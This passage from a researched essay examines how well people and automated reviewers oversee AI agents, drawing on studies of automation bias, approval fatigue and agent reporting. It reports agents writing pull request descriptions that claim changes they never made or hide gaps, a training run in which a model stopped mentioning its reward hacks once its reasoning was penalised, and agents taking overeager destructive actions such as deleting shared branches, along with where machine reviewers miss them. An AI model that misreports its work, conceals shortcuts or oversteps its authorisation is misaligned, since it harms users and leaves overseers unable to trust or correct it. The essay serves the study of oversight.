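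Gong and colleagues read 432 partly or wholly misaligned pull request descriptions and found that 45% claimed changes the agent hadn't made and 22% understated the scope of the changes. Reviewers accepted 28% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80% of the others. Some of the descriptions were placeholder text, so reviewers may have rejected those requests because the work was unfinished rather than because the descriptions were false.

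The low figures and the 37% are compatible because agents usually describe the right piece of work but often get something wrong about how complete it is. An approver can mostly trust the description to learn what a change is about, but one who is about to delete the old database needs to know whether anything is missing, and agents' reports are weakest on that point.

### What happens when admissions count against the agent

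Training may cause this weakness by rewarding reports that look successful. People and models that grade an agent's work may prefer a report that claims completion to one that discloses a gap. Smyth and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. They note that OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its o3 model, and then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

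Google has published a direct example of such pressure, which Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that point to hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

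In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. But this was a single small run, separate from any production model, and it looked at an agent's private reasoning rather than the report an agent gives an approver.

Approvers at checkpoints could apply the same pressure. If a company trains or selects agents based on how often approvers accept their work, an agent that writes "I couldn't test the month-end programs" will do worse than one that leaves the sentence out. Counting admissions would be just as misleading, because a fall in reported shortcuts could mean that agents are taking fewer shortcuts or that they are reporting fewer of them. The company would have to compare the reports with the logs to find out which.

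### What people catch with a better summary

Even an accurate trace doesn't help if the approver can't find the error in it, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter formats in their second study. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps, the second was a text explanation of the answer with links to screenshots, and the third was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, saw finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct.

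| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so a few people judging unusually well could account for much of the gap. Each format was also tested on different tasks, and the list may have had the easier ones. People spent over two minutes longer with the list, and some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

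The third study was better controlled. The researchers built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with a version of Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on an entry opened the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants used both interfaces, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks. Participants judged four answers with each interface, and two of the four were wrong.

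When people found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that the catch rate didn't change, with people catching 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain came from fewer false rejections, since people rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

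When people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new interface. This matters because doubt is often what leads an approver to ask a colleague or wait a day.

The participants all worked for one large technology firm and had used agents before. They could open a browser and redo the task themselves, and many did. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces that would appear if people relied on the summary alone, though that difference could have gone in either direction. The third study's samples are also too small to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. Still, its results give companies good reason not to assume that a clearer summary will help approvers catch more errors.

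### Why a sensible process reassures people

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the process, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

A sensible process is poor evidence because agents follow one whether or not they get the answer right. Suppose 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones come from a sensible-looking sequence of steps. The odds that an answer is right then change by a factor of

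$$\frac{P(\text{sensible process}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{sensible process}\mid\text{wrong})}=\frac{0.95}{0.90}\approx 1.06.$$

Reading ten well-ordered steps should raise an approver's confidence only from 80% to about 81%, but it feels like a thorough review. In the migration, the agent investigates, plans, builds, rehearses, switches over and deletes, and this sequence looks the same whether or not the list of tables to move includes the payment terms.

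Looking at the process still catches some errors. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a hiking review had children, as the question required. People can spot a missing step if they know what they would have done themselves, but they are much less likely to spot a step the agent did badly, such as reading half a page and reporting on all of it. Removing the process creates other problems. Participants who used the checklist went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the text with links, and some said the checklist entries made little sense without the surrounding steps.

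Supporting evidence can reassure people even when the answer is wrong. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they saw a screenshot for every criterion they could think of. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, may have contributed. But even a sceptical reader can reach the wrong conclusion by checking only the evidence the agent selected.

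### A summary the approver can check

At the end of the rehearsal, the migration agent might write:

> The rehearsal succeeded. I copied all 140 tables in use, the row counts match, and the company's programs run normally on the new database. I skipped 200 unused tables. I'm ready to switch over.

Rewritten as requirements, assumptions and things not found, with links to the evidence, the same information would look something like this:

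| Part | What the approver reads | What the link opens |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement met | The 140 copied tables have the same number of rows in both databases. | The counting query, its output and the time it ran |
| Requirement not settled | Every program that uses the old database must work on the new one. I tested the 31 programs that connected between March 2 and 8. | The connection log for that week and the test results |
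| Assumption | A table is unused if no program touched it between March 2 and 8. A longer period might leave fewer unused tables. | The 200 skipped tables, with the date of the last change to each |
| Not found | I found no description of 46 skipped tables, including payment_terms. I couldn't open the finance department's job schedule. | The searches and the access error |

The original summary makes one serious overstatement. It says "the company's programs" run normally, but the agent had tested only the programs it knew about. An approver reading the rewritten version has several chances to notice the problem. Someone who knows the company would see that the first full week of March misses the end of the month, and the unopened job schedule shows which department to ask.

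The evidence for listing assumptions is mostly what participants did and said. In the first study, only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside the state, an assumption that affected the aquarium prices. In the second, participants praised the list of assumptions and two of them used it to find errors. But the researchers wrote the lists by hand, and an agent that writes its own list may leave out the assumption that matters. Two participants in the third study were suspicious of very short lists for this reason.

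The entry on things not found has less direct evidence behind it. Participants asked for it, and one ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other formats suggested unjustified confidence. Smyth and colleagues found that most agents with a gap in their coverage didn't disclose it on their own, which is a reason to ask for the entry. However, none of these studies tested the entry separately from the rest of the format.

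Links made checking faster in the third study but didn't lead people to catch more wrong answers. They also have to open the right record. The "deployed and healthy" report would still have passed if it had linked to its health check, which was real but run on the wrong version. Each entry should therefore identify the version and time its evidence covers. Like an approval screen built from recorded events, a link should also show what the system recorded automatically, because the agent's own description of a check may repeat the original mistake.

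The green ticks have the weakest support. In the second and third studies, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace listed it as complete, even if the agent hadn't completed it. Under that rule, "three items in the cart" would have got a tick in the pizza order. The researchers suspect the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The rewritten summary could omit the ticks, or highlight the unsettled requirements instead, as one participant suggested for the checklist.

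A separate model could also compare the entries with the log before the approver reads them. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra and a guide to the common kinds of misreport. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With the same records but only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%. A badly designed checker can accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had an older, smaller model judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. It accepted 66 of 99, while a human accepted 36, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

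A checker of this kind could confirm that the row counts match and that 31 programs ran, but it couldn't determine whether one week was long enough to find every program that uses the database. The approver's time is better spent on that question than on the row counts.

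## Why people defer to a system that is usually right

An approver who reads that the migration agent watched only one week of activity still has to act on it. If the agent's last fifty proposals were fine, many people will approve the next one anyway. Psychologists divide the mistakes that come from automation bias into two kinds. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't warn them about it, such as overlooking the payment terms because the agent's summary didn't flag them. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or even against other information in front of them, such as approving a command that deletes those terms. A related term, complacency, means watching a system less carefully because it has worked well so far.

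### Errors with and without an automated aid

*Automation* describes an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a point on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

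| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. A belief that the aid was always right doesn't explain these errors, since on average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time.

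The aid still raised their total score. With it, they got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the other 12. The real loss was probably a little smaller, because the unaided students had no wrong instruction to follow and so automatically got a perfect score in the third row. But if each of those six errors had mattered twice as much as an ordinary one, the aid would have done more harm than good.

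Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots shut down an engine when the warning system gave a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

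### Doctors with flawed advice

Recent experiments with language models show similar effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

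Physicians who received sound recommendations in all six cases averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in those three cases, the difference there was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in an earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

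Deference may be less of a worry in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell the two apart. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions the doctors would have reached anyway, the notes would look similar even if the doctors had copied it. A test of deference needs cases in which the advice is wrong, and this analysis didn't look at those separately.

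### Reliability, expertise, workload and responsibility

A system's good record gives people a reason to check it less. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20% when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no version without the ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how much they contributed to the drop.

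Expertise helped only partly. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An approver's expertise may also cover less of the task than their job title suggests. A database administrator, for example, may know a lot about indexes but little about month-end invoicing. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts rely too heavily on AI when a task lies slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language.

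Workload matters most when it makes checking harder. In Skitka's experiment, students with and without the aid found the task equally difficult, so overwork can't explain why only one group missed so many events. But according to *Cognitive reshaping*, people are more likely to defer when an AI's output is hard to verify independently. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment also relied more on the AI's estimate when time was short. In the migration, the approver is therefore most likely to defer on which programs use each table, the question the agent got wrong, because it takes far longer to check than the row counts.

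Skitka's students also made more errors the more strongly they felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Adding a colleague doesn't seem to fix this. In a second experiment with 144 students, some worked alone and others had a co-pilot who helped monitor the same displays while doing arithmetic, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Aviation Today links such results to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, which here includes the computer. A company that sends the migration plan to two approvers could have the same problem.

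### When faults are rare

Better agents make fewer mistakes, but people often miss things that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search airport baggage for 78 illegal items. Players missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in laboratory searches, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

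Suppose one agent leaves a needed table out of 20 in every 1,000 plans, and its successor does so in only one. If approvers missed these mistakes at the rates in the game, an average of 1.6 of the first agent's mistakes would get through per 1,000 plans, compared with 0.73 of the successor's. The successor makes one-twentieth as many mistakes, but the number that get through only falls by about half. An approver who would catch about 18 mistakes in 1,000 of the first agent's plans would catch one in roughly 3,700 of the successor's plans.

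Real approvers could do better than the players of a game because they may have more time. They could also do worse, because a missing table doesn't appear on the screen the way a gun appears in an X-ray.

People who rarely see a target start to answer more quickly, which causes some of these misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that the misses were easy to reduce by letting searchers correct their answers, which suggests that many had noticed the target but had already pressed the usual key. An approval screen could offer a similar chance through a simple one-minute delay before it releases the agent, so that the approver can take back a hasty click, though this won't help an approver who never looked at the request.

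### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People who oversee an agent also notice less of what is around it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They watched a recording of the agent and could pause it, let it play on to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

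With oversight, participants avoided the manipulation more often on ten sites, equally often on four and less often on two. On the site with the ticked box, the share who avoided it rose from 33% to 80%. But this doesn't show that people are good overseers. Tang and colleagues had chosen Operator because it avoided more manipulations than the other agents they tested. Participants also often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and this protected them from manipulations they hadn't recognised. Since every site contained a dark pattern, the experiment could not measure false rejections.

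Participants reported that they hadn't noticed a manipulation 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone, but with so few participants, the gap could easily be due to chance. In interviews, four said they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and two said they had inspected only the tab it opened. Another participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling.

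The screen made the problem worse by showing the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching back and forth, which often made them miss actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Working out what the agent was doing left them with less attention for the website.

### Whether oversight wears away the overseer's skill

Participants in all these experiments began with their skills intact, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents for a long time lose the abilities the job requires. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when the system fails.

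An approver needs to know the work, keep track of its current state and look for evidence against the agent's proposal. People maintain these abilities by doing the work, which they hand over to the agent, and newcomers may never acquire them. The failures that remain are the unusual ones that demand the most skill. If developers also train agents on approvals, tired approvers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will weaken review further.

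This could happen in the migration. An administrator who used to draw up the list of tables by hand would remember being called in one month-end because the invoices had failed. After two years of approving lists that an agent drew up, the administrator might not think of that failure, and a new colleague would never have experienced it.

Mitchell and colleagues have no new data, and the research they review supports some of these steps better than others. It documents lost skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI for long periods. It also shows that some experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But much of the evidence about agents consists of developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and the brain recordings Mitchell and colleagues cite come from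 people who were writing essays. They present the training loop as a possibility and describe no study that followed approvers for months and found that they caught fewer bad proposals by the end.

Critics could reply that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Having to authorise actions makes overseeing an agent harder than reading search results, but people may still be able to learn to do it. The speed of change seems a stronger objection, because an approver who has learned one agent's typical mistakes may soon be working with another that makes different ones.

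Mitchell and colleagues propose countering lost skill by having people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Once a quarter, for example, the administrator might draw up a list of tables by hand. This takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and they give no figure for how much practice is enough.

### Ways to make people think before they accept

Telling people to be careful doesn't achieve much. In her second experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid for half of the participants, and they made as many errors as the rest. Training participants that they must verify every instruction didn't significantly reduce errors either. Teaching them about automation bias worked better. Participants with this training followed 2.6 of 6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for those with the ordinary training. But they missed just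 as many events that the aid didn't announce, perhaps because they had no instruction to check. The physicians in Pakistan had far more training than this and still did worse with flawed advice, although we can't tell how much the course helped them because there was no untrained group.

Forced pauses have a poor record of helping people catch rare faults. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences*, the only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. The bursts also led to more false alarms, so people may mainly have become more willing to report a target. That trade is reasonable when a false alarm causes a short delay, but harder to justify if each one stops a team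 of engineers.

An interruption seems to work better when it gives people something specific to do. In Tao's experiment, the students who had to write a reason for each decision accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and about as many sound ones. Writing reasons takes extra effort at every decision, though, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance.

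Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that approvers record their own view before they see the agent's, but this only partly protects them. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment and the employees in Choi's all judged for themselves first, and the AI's advice still influenced them. Forming a full judgment also takes a lot of work, since an approver who drew up an independent list of tables would repeat much of the agent's investigation. Noting a few expectations first takes less work, and each department could contribute by naming the records it must not lose.

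Explanations are the least promising of these remedies. *Cognitive reshaping* concludes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better, or even worse, than their first, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The statistical uncertainty is too large to tell how big the effect is. Still, the physicians tended to rate the biased answers neutrally or negatively, so they may have sensed a problem without being able to correct it.

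Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable pilots were for their performance on simulated flights, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, and these pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. If approvers do the same, asking them later won't tell a company what they checked.

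### When deferring is the right choice

Deferring to a reliable system can be rational, though all of these remedies assume that people defer too much. Skitka's students got more events right with the aid than without it, even counting the errors it caused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it would have done better by deferring to it more.

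Checking is worthwhile only if the expected saving exceeds the cost:

$$p\,h\,L > c,$$

where p is the chance that a proposal is bad, h is the chance that a check catches a bad one, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that p is 2%, h is 75%, and an approver's time costs $60 an hour. A ten-minute check then costs $10 and pays for itself only if the possible loss is above about $670. An approver can sensibly wave through an edit to a copying script that would cost $200 to repair. But if losing the payment terms would cost the company $50,000, it is worth spending up to $750 on checking, or more than twelve hours.

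Deferring becomes a mistake when the approver has the wrong value for p. Approvers estimate an agent's reliability from experience, and they count a fault as a success until someone notices it. An agent's average record can also hide a weak spot. The migration agent may be right about 98% of tables but wrong about most of those that programs use only once a month.

Deferring can also be rational for the approver but not for the company when reviewing takes the approver's time and someone else bears the loss from a mistake. An administrator with a full inbox saves an hour by approving a plan without reviewing it, but the finance department loses its records if the plan is wrong.

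Even when deferring is the right choice, an approver who defers has no real control, because they would have approved a bad proposal too. If the company accepts that for routine edits, it can drop the checkpoint and save time. It is worse to keep the checkpoint, let the approver defer, and then give the agent more access because a person approves its work.

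## What repeated permission prompts do to review

Approvers defer most easily at permission prompts, because each prompt concerns one small step and the next may arrive within a minute. After an approver has accepted forty commands that listed files or ran tests, a forty-first that deletes a database looks much the same.

### How prompts arise and how users avoid them

A coding agent acts by writing commands, such as those that run tests or install libraries. Before a command runs, the program hosting the agent checks it against a list of permission rules. If a rule covers the command, the program runs or refuses it without asking the user. Otherwise, it pauses the agent and shows the user the command. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of permission prompts.

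Users can avoid repeated permission prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing an allow-rule that approves a whole family of commands, or switching to a bypass mode with no prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent close to unlimited permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

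Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and nothing later narrows it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Even a clear prompt may not be enough, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

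Users who still see prompts accept nearly all of them. Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts at 93% in its March 2026 report and at 97% in August. It doesn't say whether it measured both figures the same way, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful. Still, allow-rules remove many routine prompts, which should leave a larger share of questionable ones, so the approval rate should fall if users review carefully. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are willing to refuse an agent. But an approval rate can't show whether they read the commands, and testing that requires showing them a command they ought to refuse.

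### What people caught in a controlled experiment

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its machine reviewer.

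The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the machine reviewer caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the machine blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the machine allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Machine blocked | Machine allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
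| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the machine would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the machine stopped alone. Testers were also less likely to refuse the commands the machine missed (5%) than those it caught (15%).

The table also shows that if the machine reviewer had referred all 937 commands it blocked to the testers as ordinary prompts, and they had given the same answers, 800 would have run. Letting an approver overrule the machine with a reflexive click may therefore remove most of its protection.

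Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the machine's rate stayed flat. This decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, part of the drop may come from testers who click quickly and so get through more prompts. Testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure.

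Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so 3% of the time, which is how often Claude Code's users refuse prompts of any kind, their sensitivity index d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones better than chance, but not well.

The experiment probably understates how careful developers are with their own work. The testers had no stake in the codebase, so they lost nothing by approving a destructive command, and they knew less about the project than its owner would. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than the plausible mistakes agents usually make.

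Anthropic also makes the machine reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It says that business customers who use the reviewer ship about 25% more code changes. Its account of the experiment doesn't list the dangerous commands, and the reviewer may already have had rules against commands of those kinds. These problems make 13.6% a poor estimate for developers at work, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

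### Why familiar warnings stop working

People respond less to anything that keeps repeating, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it in 102 students who installed and ranked apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They also knew they could lose course credit for approving too many risky apps.

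At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group whose warning screens always looked the same refused only 55%, while the group whose screens kept changing in appearance refused 76%. The students saw only about five warnings a day, and each contained all the information they needed.

In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, a break of at least a day from the warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse a risky app. But each additional warning lowered the odds by almost 3%, so about thirty more would cancel the benefit. If coding prompts have a similar effect, a single agent task could include enough of them to cancel the benefit of a night's break.

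Harmless messages can also weaken the response to a warning people have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 online participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings, dismissing a routine message after each one. A browser security warning appeared after either the first picture or the fifteenth. When the warning looked much like the routine messages, the odds of accepting it were 2.6 times as high after the fifteenth picture as after the first. The published odds correspond to about 25% of people accepting it after the first picture and 46% after the fifteenth. Acceptance did not rise in this way for two warnings that looked different, although few people accepted them at either point.

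Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. They responded to it at about the same speed after fifteen pictures as after one. Vance and colleagues therefore conclude that the participants who saw warnings were habituated, not tired, though they acknowledge that practice at the task might also have played a part. If that conclusion is right, "approval fatigue" is a slightly misleading name. Rest may help approvers concentrate somewhat, but they will still give too little attention to a dangerous command if its prompt looks the same as those for a hundred harmless ones.

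Habituation can also set in within minutes. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a later study, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. Both results resemble Anthropic's, though noticing that text has changed is easier than judging whether a command is safe.

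### What developers say about their own reviewing

Developers describe themselves as more careful than these experiments suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so alike.

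If nearly half of developers read every prompt carefully, far more than 13.6% should notice a clearly dangerous command. Developers may be more careful with their own code than paid testers are with somebody else's, or they may overestimate how closely they read. The survey can't settle this because it relied on self-reports. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more developers become less careful than admit it.

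Many respondents seem to save their attention for certain requests. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to get through hundreds of prompts, but it depends on recognising a risky request at a glance, and a script with a harmless-sounding name can delete as much as a command that contains the word "delete". People may also drop the habit under deadline pressure, as did one interviewee who described reading nothing with three hours left to deliver.

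Salerno and colleagues warn against systems that learn permissions from users' past answers. A developer who has approved a certain command fifty times may want the agent to run it freely, or may have been in too much of a hurry to review it. In the second case, a system that treats the approvals as a lasting preference would give the agent standing permission to run a command the developer never carefully considered.

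### How the machine reviewer decides

One episode from Anthropic helps show how its machine reviewer works. A user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

When the machine reviewer is on, Claude Code first applies fixed rules. The agent may read and search files, and it may edit files inside the project, where version control (a record of earlier versions) lets the user undo changes. The user's narrow allow-rules still apply, but Claude Code suspends broad ones, such as the Python rule, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review. None of these rules covers the deletion, so it goes to the reviewer.

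In March, the reviewer received only the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. By August, Anthropic had added some facts about the setting, such as whether a repository is public or whether a command could discard unsaved work. The reviewer evaluates what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the contents of the script. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion, switching off security logs and sending data to outsiders. It then checks a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised this particular action.

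This happens in two stages. First, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the command, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. It should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Claude Code then tells the agent why it blocked the command and instructs it to look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running where no user can answer, the session ends.

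The second stage makes the reviewer block far fewer ordinary commands but miss more overeager actions. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions and on the 52 real overeager actions in its test set. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. With both stages, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the ordinary commands and missed 17% of the overeager actions.

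### What the machine reviewer misses

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also can't show whether the machine is better than people, because people had already caught every one of them, either when an employee refused the action or when someone flagged it afterwards, sometimes too late.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The reviewer would take the request as permission without checking whether it covered something so drastic.

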